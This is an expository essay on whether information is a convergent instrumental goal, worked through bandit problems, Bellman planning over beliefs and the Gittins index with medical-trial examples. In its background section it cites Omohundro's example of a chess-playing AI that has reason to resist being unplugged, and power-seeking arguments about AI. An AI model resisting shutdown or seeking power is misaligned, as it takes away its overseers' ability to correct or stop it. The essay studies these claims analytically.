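# Information Seeking as a Convergent Instrumental Goal in Bandit Problems

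## Bandit problems and convergent instrumental goals

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among fixed options whose payoffs the chooser does not know at the start. For example, a doctor has two medicines for one disease and a line of patients. Each patient gets one medicine and either recovers or does not. Each medicine's cure rate stays the same whatever the doctor prescribes, so only the doctor's knowledge changes from one patient to the next. Does a doctor who cares only about cures have a reason to find out which medicine is better, even if that means giving someone the medicine that currently looks worse? Would a doctor with quite different aims have the same reason?

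The question is whether information is a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning something useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. Writers on artificial intelligence have made that claim about survival, resources and, more in passing, information. A bandit problem is close to the simplest setting for testing the claim about information.

The medical case is also the original one. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) recounts that Thompson took up the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payout rates is in the same position as the doctor. The options are therefore called *arms*, and choosing one is called *pulling* it.

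### The parts of the problem

In the standard version, which Robbins set out in 1952, the learner pulls one arm each round and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's probability distribution. The draw does not depend on earlier rounds. The learner sees only this reward, not the ones the other arms would have given. The same arms are available in the next round. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so an arm's success probability describes it completely.

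The *horizon* is the number of pulls the learner still has, or how far ahead it counts rewards. Many mathematicians prefer to use an endless horizon and multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, a number below 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) use a discount factor of 0.99 in an example in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*. A cure a hundred patients from now then counts for about 0.37 as much as a cure today, and a cure 750 patients from now counts for less than a thousandth as much.

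*Regret* is how far the learner falls short of someone who knew the best arm and pulled it every time. Over n pulls, with μ* standing for the best arm's average reward:

regret = n × μ* − the learner's expected total reward

If the two medicines cure 60% and 40% of patients, and the doctor gives the worse one to 20 patients out of 100, the regret is 20 × 0.2 = 4 cures. The doctor cannot calculate the regret during the trial because she does not know the true cure rates.

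Regret is a biased measure for the present question, though, because it presupposes that learners should explore. Villar and colleagues point out that a rule must keep sampling every arm forever if its regret per pull is to shrink to zero whatever the arms turn out to be. The goal of maximising discounted rewards does not presuppose exploration.

Much of the formal work on goals and power uses a richer setting, the *Markov decision process*. There the learner occupies one of several states, and each action moves it to another state, perhaps by chance, where different prospects await. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the video game Pac-Man as an illustration. A player who walks into a ghost lands in a "game over" state with no way out, while a player who walks the other way keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. A bandit is a Markov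 decision process with one state. Every pull leads back to the same place and the same arms. (Mathematicians can treat the learner's beliefs as states and plan over those, but the medicines stay as they were.)

### What one patient teaches

A doctor who knows nothing about a medicine might treat every cure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This belief is the Beta(1,1) distribution. In general, the density of Beta(α,β) at a cure rate θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). The distribution's mean, α/(α+β), is the probability the doctor should give to the next patient's recovery. Updating the belief by Bayes' rule only requires counting. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that a success adds one to the pulled arm's α, a failure adds one to its β, and the parameters for every other arm do not change.

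The doctor's estimate of the cure rate starts at 1/2, the mean of Beta(1,1). One cure changes the distribution to Beta(2,1), with a mean of 2/3, while one failure changes it to Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3. Each result moves the estimate less as the counts grow. After 600 cures in 1,000 patients, one more result moves it by less than a thousandth.

Before the first patient takes the medicine, the doctor considers a cure and a failure equally likely. A cure would raise the estimated success rate to 2/3 and a failure would lower it to 1/3, so the average estimate after the test is still 1/2. The doctor can expect to choose better after a test, even though no test can be expected to raise the estimate on average.

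### Means that serve many ends

An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and pursues an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of his examples is a chess robot that values only winning games. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to resist unplugging. It also has a reason to get money, which would buy chess books and tutors.

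Information joined this list rather late. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) includes an "exploration drive" and a motive to acquire information, but treats both as part of resource acquisition. Exploration there means prospecting for resources, ultimately in outer space, and the ways of getting information include spying, breaking in and using better sensors. These examples are quite different from information seeking in a bandit problem, such as a doctor trying to learn a treatment's cure rate.

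Most people now cite the wording of the instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that having certain things makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this holds for many different goals and circumstances. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The inference needs care, because an agent may not pursue something useful if the drawbacks are too great or if it doesn't notice that the thing is useful.

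Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information, but he lists exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire and space to store. Some agents might want to remain ignorant of certain facts, or ignorance might help them in their dealings with others. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

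More recently, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information as a proposed convergent goal and counts it, along with resources and cognitive enhancement, as a way of increasing an agent's power. Most of the debate has been about power. Tarsney notes that the philosopher Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not think power-seeking is one of them, and that another philosopher, Thorstad, denies that the existing theorems about power prove what they are claimed to prove. If information is merely one more form of power, its status as a convergent goal depends on how that dispute is resolved. It would be better to test the claim about information separately.

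Outside bandit problems, it is hard to separate information seeking from other instrumental goals. If a chess robot breaks into a computer, it gets data, but also processing power and somewhere to keep a copy of itself, and an observer could not easily tell which of these it was after. In a bandit problem, the learner has no resources to gather, because it can't use earlier rewards to get anything later. No pull ends the run early, so the learner has no shutdown to avoid. The available arms never change, so it can't gain or lose options. Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by the agent's state. A bandit learner is always in the same state, so its power by this measure never changes. If it goes out of its way to try an unfamiliar arm, then, error and randomness aside, it does so to gain information.

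Most of Bostrom's exceptions also don't apply to the bandit problem. The learner has no experts to ask and no rivals to outwit, and the mathematical version doesn't penalize it for using memory or computation. The only drawback to seeking information is the reward the learner gives up when it pulls an arm that looks worse.

### Three claims that come apart

Someone who calls information a convergent instrumental goal may mean that information is worth having, that a rational learner will give up immediate reward to get it, or that real learners come to seek it. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the others.

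Bostrom defines the value of a piece of information in the standard way, as the expected result of the best decisions made with it minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. This value is never negative, because the learner can always ignore the information, and it is zero when no possible answer would change a decision. The definition assumes that the agent attaches no final value to knowing or not knowing, and that other agents cannot see into its mind, but both assumptions are acceptable in a bandit problem.

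Suppose a doctor has one patient left to treat. An established medicine cures 55% of patients, which makes it a *known arm*, an arm whose average payoff the learner already knows. The doctor's belief about a new medicine's cure rate is uniform, Beta(1,1), with a mean of 0.5. The doctor therefore prescribes the established medicine, and the patient's chance of a cure is 0.55. Now suppose a colleague mentions how one other patient did on the new medicine. This is *free information*, because receiving it reduces neither the doctor's payoff nor the available options. If that patient recovered, the doctor's estimate for the new medicine rises to 2/3 and the doctor switches. If not, the doctor stays with the established medicine. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the patient's overall chance of a cure rises to about 0.608, a gain of 0.058. If the established medicine cured 70% of patients,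 the information would have no value, because even an estimate of 2/3 would not persuade the doctor to switch.

A poisoner who wants the patient to stay ill gains exactly the same 0.058 from the remark. Without it, the poisoner picks the new medicine and succeeds with probability 0.50; with it, the probability is about 0.558. The gains match because, on average, the two medicines' estimated cure rates have the same sum with or without the remark, so it raises the average estimate for the better choice by as much as it lowers the average for the worse one. The remark is therefore equally useful to two people with opposite final goals, though it would be useless to someone who did not care whether the patient recovered.

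Without the colleague, the doctor can learn about the new medicine only by prescribing it, which means giving up 0.05 of a cure. A doctor who cares only about cures will not do this with one patient left, because there is nobody else to use the knowledge on. With more patients waiting, the choice depends on how many there are and how steeply the doctor discounts them. The poisoner gives up nothing by experimenting, since the new medicine is the one a poisoner would choose anyway. The colleague's remark is therefore worth the same to both, but only the doctor has to sacrifice something to run the experiment.

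A rational learner also would not give up reward to learn about everything. Russo and colleagues describe a learner that has pulled one arm 1,000 times for 600 successes, a second 1,000 times for 400 successes, and a third only five times for two successes. Pulling the third arm instead of the first gives up about 0.17 of an expected success, but the third arm has roughly an 18% chance of being the best. Pulling the second arm instead of the first gives up slightly more, about 0.2, and the second arm has practically no chance of being the best.

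Russo and colleagues call greedy algorithms perhaps the simplest and most common approach to problems of this kind. A *greedy learner* always pulls the arm with the highest expected immediate payoff. Russo and colleagues simulated one on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in ten thousand runs of a thousand pulls each, and it did not always end up on the best arm. Suppose it tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that arm is now 3/4, against 1/2 for the two it has never tried. Further pulls lower the estimate only to about 0.7, so the learner keeps pulling the worst arm and never tries the other two, even though information about them would be worth having.

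People who run clinical trials tend to gather more information than is best for the patients in the trial. The standard trial assigns patients at random, in fixed proportions throughout. Villar and colleagues reported in 2015 that nobody had yet used the bandit solution in an actual trial. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, replayed a trial from 2001–2002 with bandit algorithms assigning the patients. They found that at least 50% more patients would have been treated successfully, and that the trial could still have identified the best treatment with high statistical confidence. Villar and colleagues are less optimistic about statistical confidence. In their simulations, bandit rules put more patients on better treatments but had severely limited power to establish that a difference was real. Fixed randomisation makes more sense for a doctor who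 also counts the patients who will fall ill after the trial.

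## The bandit as a planning problem over beliefs

A doctor with one patient left to treat has no reason to give up any chance of a cure in order to learn, but with twenty left she may, and it is hard to judge by intuition when she does. Any expected loss from trying an unfamiliar medicine falls on the next patient and can be calculated with one subtraction. The benefit goes to later patients, and its size depends on how the doctor will use results she has not seen yet.

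The question nevertheless has an exact answer. The medicines never change, but the doctor's beliefs about them change by a fixed rule each time she sees a result. She can therefore plan over her future beliefs, much as a chess player plans over future positions. This version of the problem is the *Bayes-adaptive formulation* of the bandit.

### States, predictions and values

A *belief state* is the learner's current set of probabilities about the arms. If every arm either succeeds or fails and the learner starts from uniform beliefs, the number of successes and failures on each arm completely describes the belief state. A doctor with two unfamiliar medicines, A and B, starts with Beta(1,1) for each. If the first patient takes A and recovers, her beliefs about A become Beta(2,1), while those about B stay at Beta(1,1). The order of the results does not affect the belief state. Kaufmann (2016),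 in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, notes that a similar summary works for a broad family of reward distributions, where the learner needs only the number of observations from an arm and their average.

To plan, the doctor also needs the probability of each move from one belief state to the next. She doesn't know the true cure rates, so she uses her own predictions. When her belief about A is Beta(2,1), she expects the next patient on A to recover with probability 2/3. Prescribing A then moves that belief to Beta(3,1) with probability 2/3 or to Beta(2,2) with probability 1/3, and leaves her belief about B unchanged. This planning problem over beliefs is larger than the original problem, but she knows every probability in it.

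The *Bellman equation* then gives the value of each belief state. Write V(n, b) for the largest total reward the learner can expect with n pulls left in belief state b, p for its estimate of an arm's success probability, and γ for the discount factor:

V(n, b) = the maximum over arms of p + γ × [p × V(n−1, b after a success) + (1−p) × V(n−1, b after a failure)]

The first p is the immediate term, the chance that this pull succeeds. The rest is the future term, the value of the learner's position after the pull, averaged over the two possible results. With no pulls left, the value is zero. The learner can therefore solve the equation backwards, first for every belief state with one pull left, then for every belief state with two, and so on up to the present.

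The resulting plan is the best on average over the learner's starting beliefs, but not necessarily for every pair of true cure rates. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, compared it with simpler rules and found that one did better when the true rates were 0.1 and 0.3. A learner with uniform starting beliefs gives only a 9% chance to both rates being 0.3 or less.

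### From Bellman to Duff

The problem had a reputation for difficulty before anyone set it up this way. Jacko quotes the statistician Peter Whittle as saying that it wore out Allied analysts so much during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Richard Bellman, who developed the method of working backwards, applied it to the bandit in 1956. According to Jacko, he considered one known arm and one unknown arm, with an infinite horizon and discounting. Gluss extended the method to two unknown arms in 1962, and in 1964 Steck programmed it on a Univac computer for 25 pulls.

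*Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959) states the idea in general form, for a controller steering a physical system whose random disturbances follow an unknown distribution. The state combines the physical condition of the system with an "information pattern" that describes what the controller believes about the disturbances. In the paper's worked example, a disturbance either occurs or does not at each stage, with an unknown probability, and the information pattern reduces to two whole numbers, the numbers of stages so far with and without a disturbance. The controller plans over these two counts and the system's position.

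Duff and Barto took this up nearly forty years later in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. They call the pair of physical state and information pattern a "hyperstate", and they single out bandits as the special class in which the hyperstate consists only of the information pattern. Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), is about computing such plans approximately, and it calls the general case a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits that dissertation with the formulation, though its main components already existed in 1959.

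### One unknown medicine against a known one

Small cases can be solved by hand. Suppose the doctor's belief about a new medicine is Beta(1,1), an established medicine cures a known fraction λ of patients, and she does not discount. She learns nothing by prescribing the established medicine, so if she is going to try the new one at all, she should try it first, because waiting leaves fewer patients to benefit from the result. She therefore only needs to compare giving everyone the established medicine with starting on the new one and then choosing as well as she can.

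With one patient left, she compares λ with 1/2. The *break-even payoff* is the known arm's payoff at which an optimal learner is indifferent between the two arms, and here it is 1/2.

With two patients left, giving both the established medicine yields 2λ expected cures. Starting with the new medicine yields 1/2 from the first patient, after which her estimate is 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability. For any λ between those two figures, she keeps the new medicine after a cure and switches after a failure. The plan yields

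1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × λ) = 5/6 + λ/2

This equals 2λ when λ is 5/9, or about 0.556. If the established medicine cures 55% of patients, trying the new one first yields 1.108 expected cures, and staying with the established one yields 1.100. Trying the new one first loses 0.050 expected cures on the first patient and gains 0.058 on the second. The colleague's remark earlier produced the same 0.058 gain because it gave the doctor the same information that the first patient now provides. The net gain is less than a hundredth of a cure, but it makes the new medicine the better choice for the first patient.

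With three patients left, she first needs the value of each position that the first result could leave her in. After a cure, her belief is Beta(2,1) and two patients remain. Continuing with the new medicine yields 2/3 from the next patient. Another cure would raise her estimate to 3/4 and she would keep going; a failure would return it to 1/2 and she would switch. That comes to 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × λ), or 7/6 + λ/3, which is more than 2λ as long as λ is below 0.7. After a failure on the first patient, her belief is Beta(1,2), and for any λ above 1/2 she gives both remaining patients the established medicine. For λ between 1/2 and 0.7, starting with the new medicine therefore yields

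1/2 + 1/2 × (7/6 + λ/3) + 1/2 × 2λ = 13/12 + 7λ/6

Setting this equal to 3λ gives a break-even payoff of 13/22, or about 0.591. The same procedure gives 77/125 for four patients. The *information bonus* is the break-even payoff minus the arm's expected immediate payoff, which is 1/2 in both cases.

| Patients left | Break-even payoff | Information bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 | 0.056 |
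| 3 | 13/22 ≈ 0.591 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 77/125 = 0.616 | 0.116 |

If the established medicine cures 60% of patients, a doctor with three patients left will never try the new one, while a doctor with four will start with it. They have the same beliefs and the same medicines, and both care only about cures. (How far the break-even payoff rises over an endless, discounted horizon is the question the Gittins index answers.)

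The two-patient case also shows that information can be useful without being worth an experiment. Suppose the established medicine cures 60% and somebody offers the doctor a free report of one earlier patient on the new medicine. She should accept, since a good report would raise her estimate of the new medicine to 2/3 and change her prescription. But she should not run the experiment herself, because she would lose 0.1 expected cures on the first patient and gain only 0.033 on the second. The same holds for every λ between 5/9 and 2/3. Above 2/3, as in the earlier case of the 70% medicine, even a good result would not change her prescription, so the report has no value. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general principle that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that prevents higher future returns.

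### Where the information seeking comes from

Every term in this calculation is an expected number of cures, with no added reward for learning. The doctor tries the new medicine only because what she learns will make her later prescriptions better on average. Jacko proves that the optimal plan stays the same even if the learner receives no reward after each pull, when it learns something, and instead receives a single reward at the end equal to its total number of successes.

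A designer could have built an agent to value knowledge for its own sake. Bellman and Kalaba's mathematics also covers this case, because it lets the final score depend on the physical outcome, the final information pattern, or both. For a learner that cares only about reward, the future term is zero at the last pull whatever it believes, so it pulls the arm with the higher estimate. A learner that also values knowledge might instead give up some expected reward to try an unfamiliar arm, even though no later pull can use the result.

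The reward-only learner also gives up immediate reward in more complex cases. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) numerically solves the Bellman equation for a gambler choosing between two coins. The gambler knows that one of two situations holds. In the first, coin 1 wins 55% of the time and coin 2 wins 30%; in the second, coin 1 wins 45% and coin 2 wins 70%. Tossing coin 2 reveals much more about which situation holds, because its odds differ more between them. Over a range of beliefs, the optimal policy picks coin 2 even though coin 1 is more likely to win the next toss, and this range is wider when the discount factor is higher.

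Hirling and colleagues also consider a symmetric version, in which both coins have the same pair of possible odds and exactly one of them is the good coin. A win on one coin gives the same information as a loss on the other, so both tosses are equally informative. The future term is therefore the same for both coins, and the best policy is to toss the one that looks better. Even with a long future, a learner has reason to give up immediate reward for information only if the arms differ in how informative they are.

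The learner must also take its own future learning into account. Duff and Barto describe a shortcut from the 1960s in which the planner treats its current estimates as the truth, computes the best plan, takes one action, updates the estimates and starts again. In a bandit problem, this planner is a greedy learner. A doctor who plans this way for a thousand patients expects 550 cures from the established medicine, which works 55% of the time, and 500 from the new one, so she prescribes the established medicine to everyone. Her plan leaves out the possibility of trying the new medicine and then choosing between the two based on the result. When the full calculation includes that possibility, trying the new medicine is the better choice even with only two patients left.

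Many practical algorithms are explicitly designed to seek information. Russo and Van Roy introduced one of these, information-directed sampling, and Hirling and colleagues adapt it to discounted rewards. At each step, it chooses actions with a low ratio of expected reward loss to expected information gain. A tuning parameter sets how much the information counts, and at one extreme the algorithm is greedy. Such a rule can perform very well, but its exploration is no evidence that information is a convergent instrumental goal, because the designers built that exploration in. The Bellman equation is better evidence because the information seeking follows from a goal that does not include information.

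### How fast the belief states multiply

Tracking the counts of successes and failures instead of their order greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. An unknown arm pulled 100 times can produce 2^100 different sequences but only 101 different pairs of counts. A plan must also cover the counts possible after fewer pulls, and *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) gives the total for one arm over N pulls as (N+1)(N+2)/2. For 100 pulls this is 5,151 belief states, which a computer can handle easily.

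Each further unknown arm adds two more counts, and these combine with all the others. Villar and colleagues give a formula for the number of evaluations needed with K unknown arms and a horizon of T pulls:

(T−1)! / [(2K)! × (T−2K−1)!]

For a horizon of 100, this comes to about 3.8 million evaluations with two arms, 1.1 billion with three and 16 trillion with five. The number also grows with the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a doctor who ignores rewards discounted to less than a thousandth of their value must still look about 690 patients ahead, which takes about 145 trillion evaluations with three medicines.

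Researchers disagree about how soon exact planning becomes infeasible. Jacko found a widespread belief that even two arms are too hard, and he quotes a standard textbook that calls the computation "hopelessly intractable" in relatively benign cases. He shows that this is wrong for two success-or-failure arms. On an ordinary computer, his program solved the problem for about 1,000 pulls in minutes and for about 4,000 in days, and with 32 gigabytes of memory it could reach 4,440. Previous publications had mostly stopped near 100. Exact planning is therefore feasible for a trial of two medicines. But better programming does not stop the work from growing with the number of arms. With K arms and a long horizon, doubling the horizon multiplies the work by roughly 2^(2K), which is 16 for two arms and about a thousand for five.

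The growth is worse once actions also change the surroundings. Duff reports that the number of hyperstates then rises exponentially with the planning horizon, so he turned to simulation and learned approximations. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also treats planning over beliefs as generally intractable and trains a neural network to approximate the belief updates. The equation shows that an ideal planner will sometimes give up immediate reward for information, but a doctor or a network that cannot solve it might use a rule that explores too little or too much.

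### Whether a belief is really a state

The formulation depends on treating a belief as a state, which is open to doubt. MIT's *L23 Bandits* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes a bandit as a Markov decision process with a single state and rewards unknown to the learner. *Bandit problems and the four classes of policies*, a post on a reinforcement learning mailing list, argues that a bandit is a dynamic program whose state is the belief about each arm. These descriptions are compatible because the first describes the medicines and the second describes the doctor's planning problem. The difference matters because arguments about power rely on counting the states an agent can reach, so their conclusions depend on what counts as a state.

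A belief works much like a state. The learner's counts contain everything from the past that helps predict what comes next, as a state should. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) notes that the best policy depends on the whole history in the original description of the problem, but only on the current hyperstate, which includes the belief, in the new one. Actions also affect the belief. For example, a doctor's belief about treatment A changes when she prescribes A but not when she prescribes B.

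However, the belief belongs to the learner, not to the medicines. *The Bayesian Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places it in the agent's memory. If the doctor lost her notes and forgot every patient, her belief would return to Beta(1,1), but the medicines would work as before. Bellman and Kalaba made a similar distinction in their notation, labelling the change in the physical state "observed" and the change in the information pattern "hypothesized".

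Jacko instead calls the numbers of successes and failures the "physical state" and puts the learner's starting beliefs in a separate "information state". This is reasonable, since the counts are facts that another doctor could read in the notes. For the probabilities of moving from one count to the next, he uses the learner's predictions when choosing a plan, and can use the true cure rates when testing how the plan performs. If the new medicine cures 30% of patients, an inexperienced doctor gives the move from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1) a probability of 1/2, when its true probability is 0.3.

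I don't think it matters much where the belief is stored. A doctor's memory and notes are as real as her medicine cabinet, and she would cure fewer patients if she lost them.

The harder objection is that the doctor cannot control which way her estimate moves. Pac-Man can choose to walk left, away from the ghost, but the doctor cannot choose to raise her estimate, because on average her estimate after the next result will equal her estimate now. She can only choose which medicine's estimate might change, and make a large change more likely by prescribing that medicine repeatedly.

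She can gain from a change in her belief even though she cannot control its direction, because she responds differently to good and bad news. For example, the colleague's free remark left her average estimate at 1/2 but raised the last patient's chance of a cure, since she would switch medicines after good news and keep the established one after bad news. Value is a convex function of belief, so spreading out her possible beliefs around the same average can raise the average value and never lowers it.

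This differs from gaining power by keeping options open. The doctor has the same two medicines to choose from before and after the experiment, and the experiment doesn't let her reach more belief states. With m patients left and one unknown medicine, she can reach (m+1)(m+2)/2 pairs of counts, whichever medicine she has just prescribed and whatever the result was. The number of belief states she can reach is therefore no reason to try the new medicine, even when solving the Bellman equation shows that she has good reason to try it.

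## The Gittins index and the price of information

A doctor choosing between an unfamiliar medicine and an established one needs only to compare the unfamiliar medicine's break-even payoff with the established one's cure rate. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins proved that break-even payoffs are also enough for choosing among several unfamiliar medicines over an endless, discounted horizon. The doctor can calculate each medicine's break-even payoff separately and always prescribe the medicine with the highest. This result is not obvious, because each break-even payoff compares a medicine with an imaginary established one rather than with the other medicines available.

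This number is the medicine's *Gittins index*. The index minus the expected immediate payoff is the information bonus, which is how much a learner that cares only about reward should value the chance to learn.

### Two definitions of one number

Suppose the established medicine cures a fraction λ of patients and the discount factor is γ. Prescribing it forever is worth λ/(1−γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1−γ). If the doctor starts with the new medicine and later switches to the established one, she never goes back. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* explains that she learns nothing from prescribing the established medicine, so her reason for switching still holds. She therefore only has to decide when to stop using the new medicine.

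A rule of this kind is a *stopping time*, written τ. It may depend on the results so far but not on future ones. Weber's lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, illustrate this restriction with a rhyme that advises taking toast out seven seconds before it starts to smoke. Nobody can follow that advice, because it requires knowing in advance when the toast will smoke.

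The Gittins index is the λ at which starting with the new medicine, and stopping at the best time, is worth exactly as much as never trying it. With r₀, r₁ and so on for the new medicine's payoffs:

λ/(1−γ) = the maximum over τ ≥ 1 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) + γ^τ × λ/(1−γ)]

The other definition has no established medicine in it:

index = the maximum over τ ≥ 1 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

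The numerator is the discounted reward up to the stopping time, and the denominator is the discounted time over the same period. The index is thus the highest average reward per unit of discounted time that an agent can get from the arm by choosing when to stop.

To see that the definitions agree, split the value of the established medicine at the stopping time. The part before τ is λ × (1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)), and the part after it is γ^τ × λ/(1−γ), which also appears on the right of the first equation and cancels. What remains is

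0 = the maximum over τ ≥ 1 of E[(r₀ − λ) + γ(r₁ − λ) + … + γ^(τ−1)(r_(τ−1) − λ)]

So for every stopping time, the expected discounted reward is at most λ times the expected discounted time, with equality for the best stopping time. λ is therefore the highest achievable ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time.

Take a new medicine with a uniform belief, Beta(1,1), and a discount factor of 0.9. Stopping after one patient gives a ratio of 0.5. Stopping at the first failure does better. The chance that the first t patients all recover is 1/(t+1), so the ratio is

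(1/2 + 0.9/3 + 0.9²/4 + …) / (1 + 0.9/2 + 0.9²/3 + …) ≈ 1.732 / 2.558 ≈ 0.677

The best rule reaches 0.703. It also stops if the first or second patient fails to recover, but after two cures it continues despite a single failure.

Stopping after one pull always gives a ratio equal to the arm's expected immediate payoff, so the index can't be lower than that and the information bonus can't be negative. If the next result could change the learner's estimate, it could raise that estimate, and a learner who pulls again only after such a rise gets a higher ratio than one who always stops after one pull. The bonus is therefore positive for every arm the learner can still learn about, whatever the payoff measures.

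The index is also a price, since λ in the last equation could be a fee for each pull. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, describe the index as the highest price worth paying for further play.

### The theorem and its proof

A learner maximises expected discounted reward by always pulling the arm with the highest index. This result, the index theorem, came as a surprise. Weber repeats a story in which a well-known mathematician, asked what he would think if somebody had solved the bandit problem, replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

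The theorem breaks one very large calculation into several small ones. A doctor with three medicines and a discount factor of 0.99 needed about 145 trillion evaluations to plan 690 patients ahead. With the index method she needs about 237,000, according to the formula Villar and colleagues give, and this number does not grow with the number of medicines because one table of indices serves them all. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices* finds each entry by guessing λ, checking whether the new arm beats it, and halving the interval until the answer is accurate enough. A table for 5,151 belief states took just over four minutes to compute. Small errors in the table change the choice only when two arms have nearly equal indices, and the wrong choice then loses little reward.

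*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives the shortest proof, in which a casino charges a gambler for every pull.

With one arm and a fixed charge equal to the arm's index, a gambler who stops at the best time breaks even on average, as the equation above shows. Now suppose the casino lowers the charge whenever the gambler would otherwise leave. The charge starts at the arm's index, drops to match the index whenever the index falls below it, and never rises. Weber calls this the *prevailing charge*. For the medicine in the example, it starts at 0.703. After a cure, the index rises to 0.800 and the charge stays at 0.703, so the gambler is on a favourable run. After a failure, the index and the charge both fall to 0.500. The prevailing charge is just low enough that a gambler who never leaves during a favourable run breaks even on average.

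Next, give the gambler several arms, with the prevailing charge to pay on whichever one they pull. No strategy makes an expected profit. The gambler can at best break even on each arm alone, and moving between arms doesn't help. This step needs all three of the theorem's conditions:

- The arms are independent, so results on one arm give the gambler no clue about when to pull another.
- Unpulled arms are frozen, so an arm is in the same condition when the gambler returns to it.
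- Discounting is geometric, so a delay of d rounds multiplies every later reward and charge on an arm by the same γ^d. It cannot turn a losing continuation into a winning one, and it shrinks the gains from a favourable run.

Expected rewards are therefore never more than expected charges, whatever the strategy.

It remains to find the strategy under which the gambler pays the most in charges. Each arm has its own sequence of charges, which never rises and depends on the results of that arm's pulls but not on when they happen. (This again requires independent arms that stay frozen when not pulled.) In Weber's example, one arm's charges run 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another's run 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Discounting makes early payments count for more, so the total is largest when the gambler merges the two sequences in descending order: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Because charges never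 rise, the gambler can do this without foresight by always pulling the arm with the highest current charge.

A gambler who always pulls the arm with the highest index produces this order. This gambler never leaves an arm during a favourable run, because the arm's index is then above a charge that was already the highest. The gambler therefore breaks even. Any strategy's expected reward is at most its expected charges, which are at most the index strategy's expected charges. Those equal the index strategy's expected reward, so no strategy has a higher expected reward than the index strategy. This result holds without the casino, because the charges were only used to compare strategies.

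### What information is worth

The indices below come from the tables of Weber, for a discount factor of 0.9, and Villar and colleagues, for 0.99.

| Belief | Expected payoff | Index at 0.9 | Bonus at 0.9 | Index at 0.99 | Bonus at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.5000 | 0.7029 | 0.2029 | 0.8699 | 0.3699 |
| Beta(1,2) | 0.3333 | 0.5001 | 0.1668 | 0.7005 | 0.3672 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.5000 | 0.6346 | 0.1346 | 0.7844 | 0.2844 |
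| Beta(6,6) | 0.5000 | 0.5581 | 0.0581 | 0.6504 | 0.1504 |

Patience raises the bonus a great deal. A doctor with a discount factor of 0.99 should try a completely unknown medicine even if the established one cures 86% of patients. A doctor with a discount factor of 0.9 should try it only if the established one cures no more than 70%. After one failure, the first doctor should still prefer the new medicine to one that cures 70%, though she now expects it to cure only a third of patients.

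Evidence lowers the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, five cures and five failures leave the estimate at 0.5 but cut the bonus from 0.20 to 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.99, one failure hardly lowers the bonus, while one cure lowers it to 0.24, partly because the cure raises the estimate to 2/3 and a cure rate can't exceed 1.

Even when the bonus is positive, the learner gives up immediate reward only if the arm with the highest index has a lower estimate than some other arm. In Weber's table, at a discount factor of 0.9, a medicine with belief Beta(2,3) has an index of 0.5163, and one with belief Beta(6,7) has an index of 0.5156. The doctor should therefore prescribe the first, less familiar medicine, even though its estimated cure rate is 0.400 and the other's is 0.462. This lowers the next patient's estimated chance of a cure by about 0.06 in exchange for what the doctor learns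 from the result.

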